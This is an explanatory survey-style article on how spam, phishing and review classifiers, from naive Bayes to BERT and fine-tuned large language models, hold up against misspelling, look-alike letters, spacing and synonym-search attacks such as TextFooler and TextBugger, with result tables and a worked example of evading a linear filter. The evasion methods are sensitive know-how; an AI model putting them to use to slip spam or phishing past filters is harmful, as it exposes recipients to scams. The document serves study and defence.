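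Pretraining should help most when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. If the labelled spam contains "prize" hundreds of times and "jackpot" never, a word-count model gives "jackpot" no weight. A pretrained model starts with related vectors for the two words, because they occur in similar sentences in general text, so part of what it learns about "prize" carries over to "jackpot". This gives it an advantage over models trained from scratch, but shallow classifiers can benefit from pretraining too. A support vector machine, for example, can take word2vec or GloVe vectors as input, and these are also trained on large amounts of general text.

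### Thirty-one filters and six alterations

The 2022 study by Salman and colleagues tests the claim directly. They trained 31 models on a collection of more than 50,000 English text messages, about 27% of them spam. The sixteen shallow models included support vector machines and random forests, which took either word counts or word vectors as input. Among the fifteen deep models were LSTMs, convolutional networks and pretrained transformers. The researchers then altered 225 held-out spam messages in six ways:

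- For paraphrasing, they restructured sentences with a commercial rewriting tool and replaced spam keywords with synonyms.
- For random word edits, a program deleted, swapped, replaced or added words.
- For look-alike letters, they rewrote keywords with similar characters from other alphabets.
- For letter swaps, a program substituted, deleted, inserted or exchanged letters, which turned "details" into "detials".
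- For spacing, they put a space between all the letters of a keyword.
- For the hybrid alteration, they combined spacing with look-alike symbols, as in "p @ y m e n t".

The keywords came from a list of the 200 most frequent in the study's spam. These are all fixed alterations, since the researchers made every change before giving the messages to any model. All 225 messages are spam, so accuracy here means the share that a model caught.

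| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Letters swapped | Spaced out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer | 92.9% | 83.6% | 89.3% | 51.6% |
| BERT, a pretrained transformer | 89.8% | 77.8% | 69.8% | 24.9% |
| LSTM trained from scratch | 75.1% | 53.3% | 56.0% | 9.8% |
| Support vector machine on word2vec vectors | 83.1% | 76.0% | 39.6% | 11.6% |
| Support vector machine on TF-IDF word weights | 80.9% | 51.1% | 35.6% | 28.4% |

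The best evidence for the claim comes from letter swaps. They lowered the share of spam caught by 3.6 percentage points for RoBERTa, 19.1 for the LSTM and 45.3 for the support vector machine on word weights. RoBERTa still caught 201 of the 225 spam messages, while the support vector machine caught 80, a gap far too large to be due to chance. In a larger test, RoBERTa flagged only 8 of 10,022 legitimate messages, so it was not simply flagging everything. However, it caught just 37% of the spam in that test, which is hard to reconcile with the 92.9% in the table.

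Spacing, however, was the most damaging alteration for thirteen of the fifteen deep models, as one would expect if sub-word tokens help only when part of the word stays intact. The LSTM caught 9.8% of the spaced-out spam, the lowest figure in the table and about a third of what the support vector machine on word weights caught. Among all 31 models, a convolutional network with GloVe vectors did worse, at 7.1%, as did a support vector machine with the same vectors, at 2.2%. Even BERT fell slightly below the word-weight model. The advantage on spaced-out text therefore belongs to some pretrained models, chiefly RoBERTa, rather than to deep models in general.

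The results on paraphrased messages can separate the effect of pretraining from that of depth. The two support vector machines in the table differ only in their input. When synonyms replaced the keywords, the one that used word weights lost 29.8 points and the one that used pretrained word vectors lost 7.1, less than RoBERTa's 9.3. So the argument seems right that pretraining supplies synonyms, but a shallow classifier can benefit from them too. The word vectors helped little against misspellings, presumably because word2vec has no useful vector for "detials".

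One result in the study counts against the argument from context. A convolutional network that started from word2vec vectors and adjusted them during training caught 91.1% of the original spam, 88.9% after letter swaps and 42.2% after spacing. After letter swaps, it caught only one message fewer than RoBERTa, although it lacks a transformer's ability to compute a new vector for each word from the whole message. It may have treated unknown words as a sign of spam, much as models trained on the Enron emails did in the tests by Gao and colleagues. This would have raised its score because the test contained only spam. A support vector machine that learned only from spam and used three-word phrases as input had the highest score of all 31 models after letter swaps, 96.4%, but it had also flagged 98.8% of legitimate messages in the larger test.

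The choice of keywords may also have favoured the deep models. Words that occur often in spam are likely to have large weights in a word-count model, so altering them disguises the words that model relies on most. RoBERTa may rely on other words, which a search attack would try to find. The study is therefore good evidence that pretrained models cope better when a spammer disguises the obvious words, but much weaker evidence that they do so when the spammer can experiment with the filter.

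### The journal version and large language models

Salman, Ikram and Kâafar (2024) extended this work in *Investigating Evasive Techniques in SMS Spam Filtering*, published in IEEE Access. The new collection had more than 68,000 messages, 39% of them spam, according to the abstract printed in Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *New Machine Learning Study Findings Reported from Macquarie University* (2024). The abstract calls the performance of most shallow models and anti-spam services inadequate, but does not claim that deep models are safe. Salman and Basta (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, summarise the findings more bluntly, saying that every type of detector was susceptible to manipulation, including those built on transformers.

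Salman and Basta also tested large language models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, which can label a message as spam from a written instruction, without any training on spam. They altered 300 spam messages, this time more lightly. The visible edits changed one character in each keyword and left links and phone numbers alone. Other edits inserted invisible characters or used look-alike letters. Most, but not all, of the models withstood the changes, and fine-tuning on labelled spam made them considerably more robust.

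A high catch rate on altered spam is weak evidence of resistance if the model also flags much of the legitimate mail. Given only an instruction, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 caught 98.4% of unaltered spam but also flagged 52.6% of legitimate messages. Fine-tuning solved this problem for Mixtral, which reached 98.61% accuracy with both kinds of error below 2%.

Spam also changes without deliberate disguise, as new scams replace old ones. When Salman and Basta trained models on an older collection and tested them on a recent one, the fine-tuned language model lost much less accuracy than the older models. Handling new scams is different from resisting altered text, but pretraining could plausibly help with both, and experiments on reviews have examined it in more detail.

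### Edited reviews

A classifier can label text correctly by relying on words that merely tend to accompany the label. In a collection of film reviews, "horror" may occur more often in unfavourable reviews and "romantic" in favourable ones, and a linear model trained on them gives weight to both words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested how far models depend on such associations in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to edit about 2,500 reviews, making only the changes needed to turn favourable reviews unfavourable and vice versa. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The genre, the plot and most of the wording stayed the same, so a model that relied on them would tend to give the old label.

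The first two columns of figures below show accuracy after training on about 1,700 original reviews. The last column shows accuracy on edited reviews after training on both those originals and their edited versions.

| Model | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Edited reviews, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 91.2% |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% |
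| LSTM trained from scratch | 79.3% | 55.7% | 92.0% |
| LSTM with ELMo, a pretrained language model | 81.9% | 66.7% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 95.1% |

On edited reviews, the shallow models did no better than chance, and the LSTM trained from scratch did only slightly better. BERT's accuracy fell by about 5 points. Training on more original reviews didn't close the gap. A support vector machine trained on 19,000 of them still reached only 60.9% accuracy on the edited reviews, compared with 88.3% for BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT may have benefited from a larger body of text in which the misleading associations did not hold.

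A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers took the training reviews, deleted the passages that editors had changed, and trained the models on what was left. BERT then classified 49.2% of ordinary reviews correctly, while Naive Bayes, the support vector machine and the LSTM trained from scratch classified 58% to 60% correctly, so those three had learned something from the incidental words.

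The last column of the table shows that the shallow models could have avoided this failure. Once the training data included edited reviews, the gap between BERT and the support vector machine on such reviews shrank from 31 points to 8. Pretraining seems to have given BERT some of what the other models could learn only from edited reviews. The benefit also depends on the task. When Kaushik and colleagues had people edit sentence pairs in a similar way, BERT's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 39.7% on pairs with a new first sentence. Guessing would get about a third right.

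These results don't measure resistance to a search attack. The edits reverse the correct label, whereas an attack is meant to preserve it, and the editors did not use a classifier's scores to choose their changes. A model does well on the edited reviews by responding to small changes in wording, but TextFooler and similar attacks exploit models that respond when they shouldn't. A model that overreacted to every changed adjective could do well on the edited reviews and badly against synonyms.

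### Unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at what happens when the test data come from a different source than the training data. They trained models on long reviews by members of the public and tested them on short ones by professional critics, and did the same in the other direction. They also moved between types of restaurant, kinds of product and genres of writing. Here are some results for models trained on the long film reviews:

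| Model | Long reviews by the public | Short reviews by critics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9% | 78.3% | −7.6 |
| LSTM with word2vec vectors | 89.9% | 63.7% | −26.3 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec vectors | 91.0% | 83.0% | −8.0 |
| BERT | 91.8% | 87.6% | −4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | −3.4 |

The pretrained transformers lost the least accuracy. Extra layers did not help the other deep models, and the LSTM lost more than three times as much accuracy as the bag of words. High accuracy on the familiar long reviews did not guarantee a small drop on the short ones either. The convolutional network scored within a point of BERT on the long reviews, but its accuracy fell almost twice as much as BERT's on the short ones.

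Hendrycks and colleagues could only partly explain the transformers' lead. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT, also did better on unfamiliar reviews, so the size and variety of the pretraining data probably matter. But models that used GloVe word vectors, which were trained on about 840 billion tokens, still had larger drops in performance than BERT, which was trained on about 3 billion. Transformers train by predicting missing parts of ordinary text, and this may account for some of the difference.

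The transformers were also better at detecting text unlike their training data. The researchers gave film-review classifiers other material, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and used low confidence as the warning sign. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of this material, the share of ordinary film reviews flagged by mistake averaged 88.4% for the bag of words, 92.2% for the LSTM with word2vec vectors and 33.0% for BERT. A spam filter could use low confidence to send doubtful messages to a person, but it would have to catch messages designed to look normal, and these tests contained none.

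Nobody had written these reviews and posts to fool a classifier. The tests measure average accuracy on text from a new source, so a model can do well on them and still do poorly against a search attack, which looks for the version of a text on which that particular model does worst. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial examples, arguing that such examples often have little to do with real-world performance. That is a fair objection for film reviews, but it carries less weight for spam, where senders do rewrite messages until they get through.

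Pretraining has limits even where nobody alters the messages. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested the same families of models on reviews after randomly flipping 30% of the training labels. BERT lost 11 points of accuracy, and an LSTM with word2vec vectors lost 3. Mishra and colleagues conclude that transformers are less robust to noisy data than older models, though their bag-of-words model lost 21 points, more than BERT. Wrong labels are a problem for filters that learn from users' spam reports, but they are a separate problem from altered messages.

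### Recent tests on phishing emails

Recent comparisons that include shallow models support the claim less than the SMS study did. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes an attack on five classifiers that took word2vec vectors as input. The attack used DeepWordBug, the misspelling method of Gao and colleagues, with 498 phishing emails for each classifier.

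| Classifier | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 84.3% | 2.2% |
| Logistic regression | 88.0% | 3.0% |
| Neural network | 92.4% | 28.5% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 33.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.5% | 65.7% |

The neural network resisted altered text much better than the two linear models, as the claim predicts. But it did worse than the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and far worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an email the label of the most similar training examples. Neither has learned layers. Their lead may be partly due to how they compute confidence. A nearest-neighbour score is typically the share of neighbours with a given label, which changes only when one neighbour replaces another. DeepWordBug ranks words by how much they change the score, so a score that rarely changes gives it little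 information for choosing which words to alter. The neural network was also basic, with no pretraining beyond its word vectors, so the result can't be extended to transformers.

Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained a shallow model, logistic regression on TF-IDF word weights, and fine-tuned a deep one, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), on emails from the same six public collections. Both classified more than 98% of ordinary test emails correctly. On 275 altered emails, logistic regression got 64.00% right and DistilBERT 63.64%, a difference of one email. But the two models made different mistakes. Each got about 25 emails wrong that the other got right, and the words that most influenced their answers did not overlap. Logistic regression relied on words such as "click" and "account", while DistilBERT drew on a wider range of names and ordinary words, which did not make it more accurate on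 these emails.

The two models tie overall because each did better on one type of email. DistilBERT missed 15 of the 163 phishing emails and logistic regression missed 21, a slight advantage for the deep model if only missed phishing matters. But DistilBERT also flagged 85 of the 112 legitimate emails, compared with 78 for logistic regression.

It is unclear how much of the damage came from the alterations, because the altered emails came from a different collection than the ordinary ones and would have been unfamiliar to both models anyway. On 5,000 new, unaltered phishing emails generated by a program, DistilBERT caught 89.0% and logistic regression 85.0%, in line with what Hendrycks and colleagues found for unfamiliar reviews. Other researchers had also made the 275 altered emails before either model existed, using TextFooler, DeepWordBug, BAE and another synonym attack. The test therefore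 measures how well altered emails transfer to these models, and attacks aimed at each model in turn could still show that one is harder to fool.

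## The case that deep models are no safer

Deep models may be no harder to fool on purpose, even if they cope better with ordinary misspellings and unfamiliar reviews. Every classifier that learns from examples picks up links between words and labels that hold in its training data even though the words have no real bearing on the labels, and adding layers doesn't remove these links. Random edits seldom exploit them, but an attacker who can query the model and search for them will usually find enough to change its answer.

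Most of the experiments behind this view appeared between 2018 and 2021. They tested LSTMs, convolutional networks and the original BERT, so they are too old to be a guide to what a company would install in 2026. But they include some of the few search attacks that researchers have run on shallow and deep models side by side.

### Early attacks on deep networks

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, attacked a network with nine learned layers that processes text one character at a time. It was trained to sort 560,000 short encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as Company, Building and Film. The researchers used gradients to find the phrases that most affected its answers, then counted how often each phrase appeared in each class. For Building, the most frequent was "historic" (7,279 appearances), ahead of "building" (4,954).

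The network classified an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange as Company with 99.7% confidence. After the researchers inserted the word "historic" before "principal stock exchange of Uganda", it classified the entry as Building with 88.6% confidence. Entries on buildings probably mention history more often than entries on companies, but the added word does not change what the entry describes. A smaller, word-level network made a similar mistake with a favourable review that called a Spider-Man film better than anything from "last summer". When the researchers changed this to "last boring summer", the network went from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative, although "boring" described other films.

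Liang and colleagues report 26 altered encyclopedia entries that the network misclassified into the class they had chosen. The average entry needed 2.5 inserted phrases, one modified phrase and 0.6 removals. But they made these texts partly by hand from only 14 originals, at about 15 minutes each, and they give no success rate for a whole test set. They also didn't try the attack on a shallow model. A naive Bayes classifier trained on the same entries would very likely link "historic" to buildings too, so the experiment shows that a nine-layer network can be fooled, but not whether it is harder to fool than a shallow model.

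Jin and colleagues ran larger tests with TextFooler, attacking three deep models on 1,000 texts from each of five collections. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Texts | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| Long film reviews | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
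| News by topic | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Real and fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

BERT did best on all five, and TextFooler also had to change more words to fool it, 6.1% of a long film review compared with 3.5% for the convolutional network. This fits the view that pretraining helps, but it doesn't help enough to be of much use. Under attack, BERT classified 11.5% of short film reviews correctly, while a program that called every one favourable would get about half right.

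A control experiment by Jin and colleagues bears on the argument that a deep model can use context to make up for a lost word. When TextFooler replaced the words that mattered most in the short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell by 74.5 points. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, it fell by 18 points, to 68.3%. BERT can evidently make up for the loss of most words but depends heavily on a few, which an attacker can find by searching.

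Jin and colleagues found it easy to get a real article classified as fake and much harder to get a fake one classified as real. Someone spreading fake news needs to do the second, so the models may be more useful against that person than the fake-news figures of 16% to 19% suggest.

### Logistic regression and deep networks under TextBugger

Jin and colleagues did not attack a shallow model, but Li and colleagues did when they tested TextBugger. They trained logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM on three collections and ran the white-box version of the attack on each. These are the attack success rates, so a lower figure means a more robust model:

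| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Convolutional network | 85.1% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| LSTM | 80.2% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

On both sets of reviews, TextBugger fooled logistic regression most often, and Li and colleagues call the linear model more susceptible. On the short reviews, TextBugger also changed a smaller share of the words to fool logistic regression (6.1%) than to fool the LSTM (10.2%). On toxic comments, however, it fooled the LSTM more often than the other two models.

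The deep models' advantage on reviews looks smaller when measured as accuracy under attack. On the long reviews, logistic regression started at 82.1% accuracy and fell to about 4% under attacks that succeeded 95.2% of the time. The LSTM started at 90.7% and fell to about 12% under attacks that succeeded 86.7% of the time. Neither model is usable at that accuracy. The success rates also differ between tables in the same paper. Another table gives rates on short reviews of 82.1% for the convolutional network and 88.2% for the LSTM, which reverses their order and cuts the LSTM's lead over logistic regression from 12.5 points to 4.5.

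### One search against four classifiers

The study by Kuleshov and colleagues is the fullest early comparison of this kind. Their shallow model was naive Bayes, which recorded only whether each word occurred in the text. The deep models were an LSTM that started from pretrained word2vec vectors, a word-level convolutional network, and a nine-layer character-level convolutional network. The texts came from about 75,000 emails (two thirds of them spam), nearly 600,000 Yelp reviews, and 6,336 real and fake news articles.

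At each step, the search tried every permitted replacement for every word and kept the one that most raised the score of the wrong label, whereas TextFooler ranks the words first. A replacement had to be the same part of speech and among the word's 20 nearest neighbours in vectors adjusted for synonyms. The altered text's probability under a simple language model also had to stay within a factor of about seven of the original's. The search stopped when the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label or when half the words had been replaced. On average, it replaced about 10% of the words.

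| Texts | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word-level convolutional network | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and other email | 97.1% → 15.1% | 99.1% → 39.8% | 99.7% → 64.5% | – |
| Yelp reviews | 88.0% → 44.5% | 94.7% → 33.2% | 94.2% → 34.5% | 94.9% → 49.8% |
| Real and fake news | 90.7% → 51.0% | 93.1% → 30.0% | 96.0% → 79.6% | 93.4% → 11.0% |

On email, the deep models were clearly ahead, and the word-level convolutional network kept more than four times the accuracy of naive Bayes. Naive Bayes beat two of the three deep models on Yelp reviews and a different pair on news. The character-level network had the best result on Yelp but by far the worst on news, 69 points below the word-level network. Within each collection, the models rank in the same order by attack success rate as by accuracy, so the mixed results do not come from the choice of measure.

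Both kinds of model misclassified altered spam in much the same way. Naive Bayes's confidence that an advert for a herbal product was spam fell from 99% to 0% after three word swaps, which changed "herbs" to "weed", "stores" to "storing" and "anywhere" to "whenever". The LSTM classified a loan offer as spam with complete confidence, but after swaps such as "application" to "petition" and "accepted" to "recognized", it classified the offer as not spam with 89% confidence.

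The email results come from a looser test than the others. Because spam is often ungrammatical, Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the language-model check for email, which gave the search more freedom. This may hurt naive Bayes more than it hurts a network, but the study has no email results with the check in place.

Models with similar accuracy under attack can also differ in how much of the input must be changed to fool them. In a parallel experiment, Kuleshov and colleagues had the same kinds of model tell real mouse genes from scrambled ones, and changed the DNA only in ways that leave the resulting protein the same. The attack reduced every model's accuracy to between 8% and 9%. But it had to change 9% to 10% of the letters for the deep models and only about 5% for naive Bayes, which the researchers take as a sign that naive Bayes is easier to fool.

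### How the results changed between 2018 and 2021

An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), gives a different impression of naive Bayes, and in fact gives two. Its abstract states that the attacks affect linear classifiers "to a lesser degree" than neural networks. Its discussion section states that they "affect linear models more". The results support the discussion:

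| Accuracy under attack | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word-level convolutional network | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 2018 | 9.0% | 24.0% | 39.0% | 53.0% |
| Yelp reviews, 2021 | 44.5% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 49.8% |
| News, 2018 | 9.0% | 37.0% | 71.0% | 11.0% |
| News, 2021 | 51.0% | 30.0% | 79.6% | 11.0% |

In the 2018 version, naive Bayes was the easiest model to fool on every collection, including email, where the figures are the same in both versions. In the 2021 version, its accuracy under attack was 35 points higher on Yelp and 42 points higher on news, while no deep model's changed by as much as 10. Its accuracy on unaltered texts had hardly changed, so the difference must come mainly from the attack. The earlier search considered 15 neighbours for each word instead of 20 and stopped at 70% confidence instead of 90%. It also had no stated rule about parts of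 speech. Such a rule removes candidates, so it may have protected naive Bayes, but it is not obvious why it would protect only that model.

The 2021 table is evidence that a shallow model can beat a deep one on reviews, but a modest change in the rules once gave the opposite result.

However, the table probably overstates the robustness of the deep models more than that of naive Bayes. A naive Bayes score is a sum, so the best swap for one word barely depends on the other swaps, and a step-by-step search should come close to the worst case that its rules allow. In a deep network, the effect of one swap depends on the others, so the same search can miss a combination that works. The LSTM's 33.2% on Yelp was far from its worst case. When Kuleshov and colleagues compared search methods separately, their full search cut an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp to 5.9%, and TextFooler cut another LSTM's accuracy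 there to 2.1%.

### Words that match a label by chance

Kuleshov and colleagues trace many of these failures to a large vocabulary and limited training text. Suppose "definitely" and "certainly" each appear as often in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones. In any finite sample, one of them may still appear more often in the favourable reviews. Among tens of thousands of words, many will be lopsided like this by chance, and a classifier cannot directly tell them from words that express an opinion. If "definitely" is one of them, an attacker can replace "certainly" with "definitely" and raise the score of a bad review without changing its meaning.

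Their calculation shows how common such words are. Take V words that are equally common in both classes, each with probability p of being the next word in a text. Let D₀ and D₁ be the total number of words in the training texts of each class. Naive Bayes weights a word by the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes. For these words the weight should be zero, but in a sample it varies around zero, roughly in a bell curve, with variance

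σ² = (1/D₀ + 1/D₁)(1/p − 1).

A word counts as "spurious" if its weight exceeds a threshold γ in the direction that the attacker wants. The expected number of spurious words is then

V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For example, suppose there are half a million words of training text per class and 20,000 neutral words, each of which makes up one in 100,000 words of text. Each neutral word then occurs about five times per class, and σ² is about 0.4. With γ = 0.5, a neutral word is spurious if it looks at least 1.65 times as common in the attacker's preferred class as in the other. About 4,300 of the 20,000 would be spurious. Ten times as much training text would reduce the number to about 120.

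More data helps less than this suggests, because the attacker can choose among synonyms and add up small gains. Imagine a bad review of 100 words in which five words express an opinion, each adding 1 to the unfavourable score, and the other 95 are neutral with eight neutral synonyms each. To cancel the score with ten swaps, the attacker needs an average gain of 0.5 per swap. Even with the larger amount of training text, a neutral word has a synonym that gives this gain about 27% of the time. About 26 of the 95 words would therefore do, and the attacker needs ten. (Real words are less convenient. Few have eight good synonyms, and common words occur often enough for the chance differences to even out.)

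Some links that an attacker can exploit aren't due to chance. The researchers suggest that spam may really mention dogs more often than cats, and that "awfully" can go with either praise or complaint. The link between "historic" and the Building class, which moved a stock exchange into that class, was probably of this sort, and no amount of extra data would remove it.

The mathematics applies directly only to naive Bayes and similar linear models. For a deep model, Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that adding a spurious word raises the wrong label's score by at least γ, and they cite their attack results as support. Pretraining may offer deep models some protection, because if it gives "definitely" and "certainly" nearly the same vector, a network can't easily treat them very differently, however lopsided the sample. But the LSTM in the study also started from pretrained vectors, and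 the search still fooled it on two thirds of the Yelp reviews it had classified correctly.

Deep models also have a weakness that naive Bayes lacks. Once a network has turned words into vectors, its later layers resemble those of an image classifier, and small shifts in the vectors can change the predicted class. In the gene experiment, Kuleshov and colleagues trained an LSTM with small disturbances added to its vectors, and its accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%. This suggests that these later layers caused part of the original loss of accuracy. The large loss that remained may come from links between symbols and labels, or from disturbances that the training did not cover.

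Chance links alone don't explain the main results well. The news models learned from only 5,300 articles, compared with 560,000 reviews for the Yelp models, so they should have had far more of these links and been much easier to fool. Yet naive Bayes and the word-level convolutional network both did better on news than on Yelp. News articles are longer and may contain more words that really separate the classes, which would make up for the smaller training set, but the study did not test this.

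### Attacks since 2024

Later work shows that deep text classifiers have remained easy to fool. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) tested widely used, publicly available models and found attack success rates between 30% and 78%. The rate varied greatly with the attack used.

The attack also affects which deep model looks weakest. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) compared several ways of choosing the words to misspell in spam. When an LSTM scored the words, the LSTM filter lost the most accuracy. With other scores, the largest losses were in a plain neural network, a transformer and DistilBERT. A filter may thus look robust because the attacker used word scores from a poorly suited model.

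A more recent search attack is GAversary, which *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* introduced in June 2026. Like the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, it evolves a population of altered texts. To propose a replacement, it hides a word and looks for others that suit the four words on either side, then keeps the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. These are the accuracies before and after the attack:

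| Model | Short film reviews | News by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 76.8% → 5.8% | 91.6% → 56.9% |
| LSTM | 77.9% → 7.0% | 91.6% → 62.1% |
| BERT | 84.2% → 19.5% | 95.1% → 73.2% |

In one review, the attack fooled the convolutional network by changing "mr" to "mister" and "undone" to "conquered". If the model relied on chance links between words and labels, one would expect it to be vulnerable to swaps like the first, which only changes the form of a title. BERT was again the most resistant model, but its accuracy on film reviews fell to less than a quarter of its original level.

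BERT's 73.2% accuracy on news under GAversary's attack reflects the limits of that attack's search more than the strength of BERT. Seven years earlier, TextFooler had cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 12.5% on the same collection. However, TextFooler changed 22% of the words and GAversary 12%, and the two studies used separately trained models. The newer paper compares GAversary with BAE and with A2T, a gradient-guided attack, but not with TextFooler.

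### A ranking that changes with the dataset

The TextBugger tests and the 2021 results of Kuleshov and colleagues contain six comparisons between a shallow model and two or three deep ones. The shallow model was the easiest to fool in three of them, on email and both sets of film reviews. In the other three it was the second hardest to fool, ahead of at least one deep model. If depth made classifiers harder to fool in general, the shallow model should have been the easiest to fool in all six.

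The six comparisons don't show that deep models are easier to fool either. In each, at least one deep model was harder to fool than the shallow one. This is weaker evidence for depth than it seems, because each comparison included two or three deep models but only one shallow one. If the rankings were random and independent, the shallow model would come first in none of the six about one time in nine. The word-level convolutional network was the hardest to fool on email, news and toxic comments, the LSTM on film reviews, and the character-level network on Yelp. An operator who chose the character-level network for its Yelp result and used it on news would have had the least robust of the four models.

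The argument that deep models are no safer also depends on how extensively an attacker can search for text that fools the classifier. GAversary needed about 130 queries per short film review against BERT, somewhat fewer than TextFooler. Both attacks used the classifier's numerical scores. A spammer who learns only whether a message arrived has much less information to guide the search.

BERT is also missing from all six comparisons. The researchers who attacked naive Bayes and logistic regression did not also attack a pretrained transformer, and the TextFooler and GAversary tests included BERT but no shallow model. Ahmed and Pourmoafi noted in 2026 that controlled comparisons between word-count models and transformers under attack were still scarce for phishing email. None of these studies tested whether BERT, which was harder to fool than LSTMs and convolutional networks, would also be harder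 to fool than a well-built word-count model under the same search and limits.

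## How keyword rules and word-count models give way

A spammer can get past a word-based filter by disguising suspicious words or adding innocent ones. A linear word-count model is vulnerable to both methods, while a simple keyword rule is vulnerable only to disguise. Rules will therefore look stronger in a test that only adds words than in one that only misspells them.

### One message, two filters

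Take the message "Claim your free prize today." A linear filter gives "free" a weight of 1.5, "prize" 2 and "claim" 1, and gives the other words zero. It also adds a fixed amount, called the bias, to every score. Here the bias is −2, and the filter flags any message that scores above zero. The score is

−2 + 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 2.5,

so the filter flags the message. Writing "pr1ze" removes 2 points and leaves 0.5, which is still spam. If the spammer also adds "meeting", a word that is common in legitimate mail and has a weight of −0.8, the score falls to −0.3 and the message passes.

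The table compares this filter with a rule that flags every message containing "prize".

| Change to the message | Linear score | Linear filter | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | Flags | Flags |
| "pr1ze" for "prize" | 0.5 | Flags | Passes |
| "pr1ze", and "meeting" added | −0.3 | Passes | Passes |
| "meeting" added once | 1.7 | Flags | Flags |
| "meeting" added four times | −0.7 | Passes | Flags |

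A spammer can evade a rule that flags the word "prize" with one misspelling, but not by adding other words, because the message still contains "prize". Adding words also can't defeat a rule that requires two words from a list, since it can only produce more matches.

The last row of the table holds only if the linear filter counts repeated words. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed that spammers could exploit this in POPFile, which counted every repetition. SpamBayes, another filter of the time, recorded only whether a word appeared, so repeating "meeting" would not have helped the spammer.

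Added words don't affect the rule, so it blocks legitimate messages that contain a keyword, whatever else is in them. If a colleague writes "The prize committee is meeting today", the rule blocks the message, while the linear filter gives it −0.8 and lets it through. Spammers who add words are thus exploiting the same weighing of evidence that protects legitimate mail. Rules can also be broad. The SMS filter that Oyeyemi and Ojo built flags a message on a single keyword match, and its keywords include "win".

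Many rule-based filters are more complicated than this. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes filters that score an email by the patterns they find in it and compare the score with a threshold. Such a filter is immune to added words only if no pattern lowers the score. If the rules subtract points for signs of legitimate mail, a spammer can add those signs.

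### What normalising the spelling repairs

Normalising the spelling of a message before classifying it turns "pr1ze" back into "prize", which restores both the rule's match and the linear filter's score of 2.5. But each trick needs its own repair, and spammers have used others. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes spammers writing "free" as "f-r-e-e" or putting an invisible web-page comment in the middle of the word.

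Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, measured how much such repairs help. They attacked a word list and four deep systems by swapping letters in offensive tweets for look-alikes. Their clean-up program looked up the official description of each unusual character, such as "Latin small letter A with inverted breve", and substituted the plain letter. This reduced the average loss of accuracy from 37 percentage points to 7. However, the program did not change ordinary digits, so it would not have repaired "pr1ze".

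Splitting run-together text into words also helped. When the researchers removed every space from the tweets, the word list caught 54% of them, as before, because a program put the spaces back first. A group of three deep networks without that step fell from 66% to zero. The difference came from how each system prepared the text, not from its classifier.

Normalising too freely causes false alarms. A rule that accepts any word one letter away from "prize" also matches "price", "pride" and "prime". A rule that ignores spaces finds "free" in "Chief Reeves". Suppose a mailbox receives 1,000 spam messages and 9,000 legitimate ones, that 100 of the spam messages misspell "prize", and that 2% of the legitimate ones contain "price". The one-letter rule catches at most 100 more spam messages but blocks 180 legitimate ones. The same mistake does less harm in a linear filter. Reading "price" as "prize"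 adds 2 points to a message, which only cancels the bias, so the message is flagged only if it contains at least one more suspicious word.

The tweet experiment measured accuracy only on offensive tweets, so it can't show how often the systems wrongly flagged inoffensive ones. One of the BERT systems caught 67% of the offensive tweets with the spaces removed, up from 61% on the originals. That could be a real improvement, or the system might have become more likely to flag any tweet, offensive or not.

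### The exact worst case for a linear model

With a linear model, a defender can work out the most damaging set of word replacements exactly. Write the score of a message with words x₁ to xₙ as

s = b + w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ),

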